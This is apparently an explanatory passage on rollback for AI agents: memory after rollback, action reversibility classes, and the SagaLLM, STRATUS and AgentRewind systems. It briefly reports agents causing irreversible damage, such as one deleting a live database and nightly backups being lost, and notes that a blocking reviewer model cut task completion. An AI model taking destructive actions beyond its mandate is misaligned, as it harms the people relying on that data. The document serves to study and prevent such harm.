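Rolling back only the agent's memory was much worse than never rolling back, presumably because the agent then worked among changes it had no record of. Rolling back without a note was also worse, since the agent could easily repeat the mistake.

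After a rollback, an agent needs to remember something from the abandoned attempt, but some of what it remembers will no longer be true. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that keeps the goal, what the agent has learned about how its environment works, the milestones of earlier attempts and the reason the last one failed. It leaves out claims about the current state, which the agent has to get from the restored checkpoint. This raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over the methods they compared it with.

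That rule is right when the rollback restores the world. If the hall won't refund the deposit, the agent has to remember having paid it. The agent should keep its memory of an outside action whenever the action's effect remains. One way to ensure this is to record outside actions in a log that rollbacks can't erase, and Chang and Geng's design includes a permanent record of this kind. Another is to give each payment a reference number, so that the bank can refuse a duplicate. The number has to come from the task, such as from the hall's invoice, because if the agent makes up a new one after the rollback, the bank will treat the second payment as separate.

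### The cost of changing course

Zhai and colleagues study what happens when a user changes the request while the agent is working. They sort actions into four classes, much like Waghmare and Sufi's five, and state what each costs if it conflicts with the new request:

| Class | Criterion | Example | Cost of a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Doesn't change the world | Reading a file | None |
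| Reversible | Has an exact undo | Creating a file | The undo, usually cheap |
| Compensable | Has no exact undo, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Booking a ticket that the agent can cancel for a fee | The compensation |
| Irreversible | Has no compensation, or only a prohibitively expensive one | A settled payment | The agent can't fully meet the new request |

Suppose the agent has taken $n$ steps when the new request arrives. It goes back to the point just after step $k$, which means undoing the later steps and losing the work in them. The *adaptation cost* is the sum of the two:

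$$\text{AdaptCost}(k)=C_{\text{comp}}(k+1,\dots,n)+C_{\text{waste}}(k+1,\dots,n).$$

Let step $i$ be the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. The best choice is $k=i-1$, the point just before that action. Going back to a later point leaves the conflict in place, and going back further discards more work without any benefit.

For example, an agent spends eight steps looking up venues and drafting a budget, then emails the guests a proposal for an indoor dinner in step 9. The user then asks for an outdoor barbecue instead. The agent goes back to the end of step 8, keeping its research and budget, sends the guests a correction, and plans the rest again.

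Zhai and colleagues tested this rule on three simulated jobs of 12 to 15 steps: planning an event, arranging a trip and publishing a report. The user changed the request once per run, and a separate model graded the result from 1 to 5. The main experiment divided 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3 equally among seven ways of responding to the change, five of which are shown here. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

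| Response to the change | Quality | Wasted steps | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the final request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77.1 |
| Go back to just before the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136.8 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116.6 |
| Carry on with the new request and undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 137.0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 110.0 |

Restarting wasted 14.6 times as many steps as the rule did, and the difference in quality was small enough to be chance. But that ratio depends largely on when the request changes. In every main run, the new request arrived immediately after the first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted it, so the agent rarely had more than one step to discard. In another simulation, which used a scripted stand-in for the model, some changes arrived after all such actions were complete. The rule then wasted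 2.10 steps and restarting wasted 7.67, less than four times as many.

Many of the wasted steps were only searches and drafts. In the main runs, the actions that the agent had to undo or compensate for averaged 0.78 and 3.44. The rule saved steps but used 17% more tokens than restarting.

Carrying on without undoing earlier actions was often good enough. When the user only added something, such as another department to invite, carrying on scored 3.63 and going back scored 3.60. Going back helped most when the user imposed a new limit, such as a maximum budget, where it scored 2.72 against 1.92 for carrying on. Carrying on did at least as well as going back at three of the four levels in a breakdown by the share of reversible tools. That breakdown is hard to reconcile with the main results, though, because carrying on scored 2.78 overall but also scored 2.78 at one level and higher at the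 other three. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, even ignoring the user's change did as well as the rule, at 2.08 against 2.07.

### What the theory leaves out

Zhai and colleagues mainly conclude that an agent's flexibility "is bounded by its reversibility". They prove this for each class of action, but each proof just restates the class's definition. For example, a compensable action has an unavoidable cost because an action without one would belong to another class. This makes the classes a useful vocabulary, but people who disagree about whether a correction makes up for a mistaken email will also disagree about the email's class, and the theory can't settle that.

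They also claim that the mix of tools predicts how hard a task is to change. Let $\rho$ be the share of the available tools that are idempotent or reversible. In a run of $n$ steps, they expect at least $(1-\rho)\,n$ actions to cause unavoidable losses. This would follow if the agent used every tool equally often, but agents don't. Suppose an agent has tools for searching, reading, drafting and sending, and only sending is irreversible. Then $\rho$ is 0.75, and the formula predicts at least 10 such actions in 40 steps. An agent that searches, reads and drafts for 39 steps and then sends one email has taken only one, and even that email causes no extra loss if it fits the new request.

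The name "idempotent" is also misleading, and "read-only" would be better. Zhai and colleagues define the class with the usual formula, under which repeating an action changes nothing further. Setting a flag fits that formula, yet they list it as a reversible action. Deleting a file fits too, so a programmer who sorted tools by the formula would conclude that deletions never need an undo.

The rollback rule covers only conflicts among compensable and irreversible actions. If the agent drafted a menu for an indoor dinner in step 6, the draft remains after the rollback, and the agent has to notice that it no longer fits.

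Rolling back can also undo too much. Suppose the agent hired a photographer in step 10, after emailing the proposal, and the photographer charges $50 for cancelling. The photographer would be as useful at a barbecue as at a dinner, but the rule still cancels the booking because it came after the conflict. The agent may then hire the same person again. Undoing only the email would avoid the $50 fee and some embarrassment. This works whenever the later actions commute with the one to be undone, meaning that their order doesn't change the result. The proof doesn't cover this option because it compares only different points at which to cut off the whole sequence. The main runs couldn't reveal the loss either, since the new request always arrived before the agent could do anything else.

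The published algorithm also undoes the discarded steps in the order they happened, whereas a saga undoes them in reverse. If an agent creates a folder and then puts a file in it, the algorithm would try to delete the folder while the file is still inside.

### Three systems that can undo

Three research systems implement rollback for different kinds of work. Chang and Geng's SagaLLM treats a plan, such as a trip with flights, trains and hotels, as a saga. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that find and repair faults in cloud services. AgentRewind is for agents that work on files, mostly in software engineering.

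| | SagaLLM | STRATUS | AgentRewind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it saves | Task data, a log of actions and reasons, and which steps depend on which | The state of the affected parts of the service | The agent's memory and its working folder |
| What triggers the undo | A failed step or a failed check | A rise in measured severity | The agent's own decision |
| Where the undo comes from | Compensations defined when the workflow is built | A matching undo for every permitted action | Saved copies of the files |
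| What it was tested on | Four planning problems | Cloud repair tasks | 82 engineering tasks, and a second set of 89 |

A system can undo only the mistakes that it detects. SagaLLM assigns detection to separate checking agents, each with a short memory so that it doesn't lose track of the rules. In one test, Claude 3.7 had to revise a family's plan for a 6 p.m. Thanksgiving dinner after the father's flight was delayed by three hours. Its new plan left the oven unattended, allowed half an hour for an hour's drive and put dinner at 6:30. A checker with a list of the rules could catch all three errors, but it couldn't catch a breach of a rule missing from the list.

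STRATUS relies on measurement instead. The severity of a fault in state $s$ is

$$\mu(s)=w_1A+w_2V+w_3L,$$

where $A$ is the number of alerts, $V$ the number of broken service agreements, $L$ the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights $w$ reflect how much each matters. Before a repair, the system records the current state. The agent may then run up to 20 commands. If the severity afterwards is no higher than before, the changes stay, and otherwise the system undoes them all. The severity after a repair attempt can therefore never exceed its level at the start, provided that every undo is exact and no other program changes the service in the meantime. The agent can safely try one repair after another.

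In one example from Chen and colleagues, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so the system keeps the upgrade. An upgrade with a faulty program raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo returns it to 15. The guarantee covers only the states before and after an attempt, which are the states other agents see. Customers also experience the states in between, and both upgrades begin by shutting down every running copy of the service. The limit of 20 commands doesn't cap how severe the problems get or how long they last. The severity measure also doesn't count damage that raises no alert, such as the loss of last year's invoices, so the system needs its separate ban on unrecoverable deletions.

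AgentRewind lets the agent decide whether to roll back, with help from a program that checks each submission against a hidden list of requirements and describes the first one that isn't met. Few jobs outside a benchmark come with such a checker, and Zhuang and colleagues list this reliance on outside checks as a limitation.

The three systems also differ in which effects they can undo. SagaLLM can cancel a hotel booking with another company if a person or the model has defined the cancellation beforehand. STRATUS refuses any action that has no undo or replaces it with one that does. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It keeps the recorded states in a stack, and an undo program works back through them from the most recent. Undoing changes is fairly easy on platforms such as Kubernetes, where an operator describes the desired state of a service and the platform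 brings it about, because it only requires restoring the old description. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that exact undo is still hard for an application's own data and for interactions with the outside world.

AgentRewind needs no prepared undos because it saves the whole working folder each time the model makes a decision. That lets it reverse changes to files that nobody foresaw. In one task, an agent had to repair a library of programs for astronomical images and catalogue a set of files. Six of these were deliberately damaged, to test that the library rejected them. The agent ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. Three ways of recovering led to different results:

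- An agent that simply carried on made new damaged files, but they weren't identical to the originals, and it met 9 of the 10 requirements.
- An agent that restarted from scratch got the original files back but lost its repairs to the library. After 26 restarts it ended with 8 of 10.
- With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the cataloguing, kept the repairs, used the right setting and met all 10.

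AgentRewind's rollback doesn't cover network requests or calls to other services. When it goes back, it gets the results of the kept steps from a log instead of sending their requests again. But requests from the discarded steps have already gone out, and the agent may repeat them on the next attempt unless the note it carries back mentions them.

The evidence for the three systems is uneven. Chang and Geng present worked examples and a table of qualities such as "Full" and "Guaranteed", but they give no success rates and didn't cancel any real bookings in their tests. Kang and colleagues later tested a simple adaptation of Chang and Geng's idea in customer service tasks. It raised the average score in 7 of the 18 combinations of model and company, but lowered it for the two strongest models at all three companies.

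STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two sets of cloud repair tasks, with models that are now well behind the best. Chen and colleagues attribute much of its success on the harder problems to its ability to undo a repair and try another.

The results for AgentRewind are the most detailed. Agents that went back partway completed 87.8% of the 82 tasks, compared with 78.0% for agents that restarted with notes from earlier attempts. Zhuang and colleagues also continued 50 runs that had failed for good. Agents completed 30% of these when they could go back and 8% when they could only carry on. The 82 tasks come from five existing benchmarks, but a language-model agent rewrote them under the team's rules. Many involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo, which suits the team's method. On the 89 original tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the five benchmarks,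 the gain over carrying on was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

The same experiment also tested prevention by having a small model review every action and block any it judged unsafe. GPT-5.4 completed only 34.1% of the tasks with this review, compared with 62.2% without it. On these tasks, a poor reviewer hurt the agent's work, while rollback improved it. But completion rates don't count any harm that the review prevented, and a better reviewer would probably block fewer useful actions.

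### How rare rollback is

Such systems are unusual. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information from one session to the next. They recorded which operations each work dealt with, and a work could count towards several:

| Operation | Works |
|---|---|
| Retrieving stored information | 269 |
| Writing it | 200 |
| Updating it | 127 |
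| Checking afterwards how the agent used it | 88 |
| Forgetting it | 66 |
| Rolling it back | 27 |

The 27 works, about 6% of the total, cover three kinds of rollback: correcting the agent's own stored information, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues call the last kind "rarer still" but give no separate count. They also found that the main tests of agents that act on stored information check whether an action was correct, but not whether the agent recorded a way to undo it. Developers aiming for a good score on these tests therefore have no reason to make their agents record one.

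The survey counts research papers, many of them about memory, so it can't show how many products in use have an undo feature. Its finding fits the three systems, which are much better at restoring files and service settings than at taking back anything that has reached another person or company.

### Setting things up for cleanup

A better model may make fewer mistakes, but it can't unsend an email. Zhai and colleagues conclude that only better tools or a different order of steps can reduce the harm from irreversible actions like this. Whoever sets up an agent can often change both the tools and the order.

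The most general method is to let the agent work on a copy. A coding agent can edit a separate branch of a program, and an agent that tidies a customer database can tidy a duplicate. Rolling back means throwing the copy away, whatever the agent did to it. The changes reach other people only when somebody merges the copy into the original, so only the merge needs a careful check. The copy mustn't share anything important with the original or be able to email real customers or charge real cards. PocketOS's test version did share something important with the live one, and its agent deleted the live database. The longer the agent works on the copy, the more the original changes and the harder the merge becomes.

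For messages, a program can hold each one in an outbox before sending it. If people notice mistakes at random, after $m$ minutes on average, then a delay of $T$ minutes lets them stop a share

$$1-e^{-T/m}$$

of the bad messages. With $m=10$, a ten-minute delay stops 63% and a half-hour delay stops 95%. If nobody looks at the agent's work until the next morning, half an hour achieves almost nothing. A delay also doesn't suit an agent that answers customers live. And a rollback has to empty the outbox along with the agent's memory, or both the old message and its replacement will go out.

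*Soft deletion* does the same for files and records. The program hides an item or moves it to a bin, as STRATUS does, and erases it only after a set time. That time should be longer than people usually take to notice that something is missing. A 30-day bin won't save a spreadsheet that somebody opens once a quarter. The agent shouldn't have permission to empty the bin. Soft deletion is the wrong choice when a person has asked a company to erase their data, because the data still exists. Ordinary deletion can also leave data behind. Ding and colleagues note that a deleted fact may survive in a summary an agent wrote earlier.

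Backups protect against whatever the other methods miss, but only if the agent can't delete them. Keeping them in a separate account, with a key the agent never has, would have saved the course website's nightly backups. A nightly backup is also half a day old on average when something goes wrong, so a shop with 1,000 orders a day would lose about 500 of them. A log of changes since the last backup can fill that gap. If other people have kept working after the mistake, copying the missing records from the backup is safer than replacing the whole database.

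The remaining irreversible steps should come as late as possible. A saga also puts them late, so that a later failure can't leave the task half done. Delaying them also makes it less likely that the agent has already taken them if the user changes the request. Suppose a job has 12 steps, one of which is irreversible, and the user changes the request once, with equal probability after any step. The chance that the agent has already taken the irreversible step is 83% if that step comes third and 8% if it comes last.

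If an agent waits to book, halls can fill up and fares can rise. Sometimes it can instead pay extra to keep the booking reversible. If a non-refundable ticket costs $400 and a fully refundable one costs $430, the refundable ticket is cheaper on average once the chance of cancelling exceeds about 7%.
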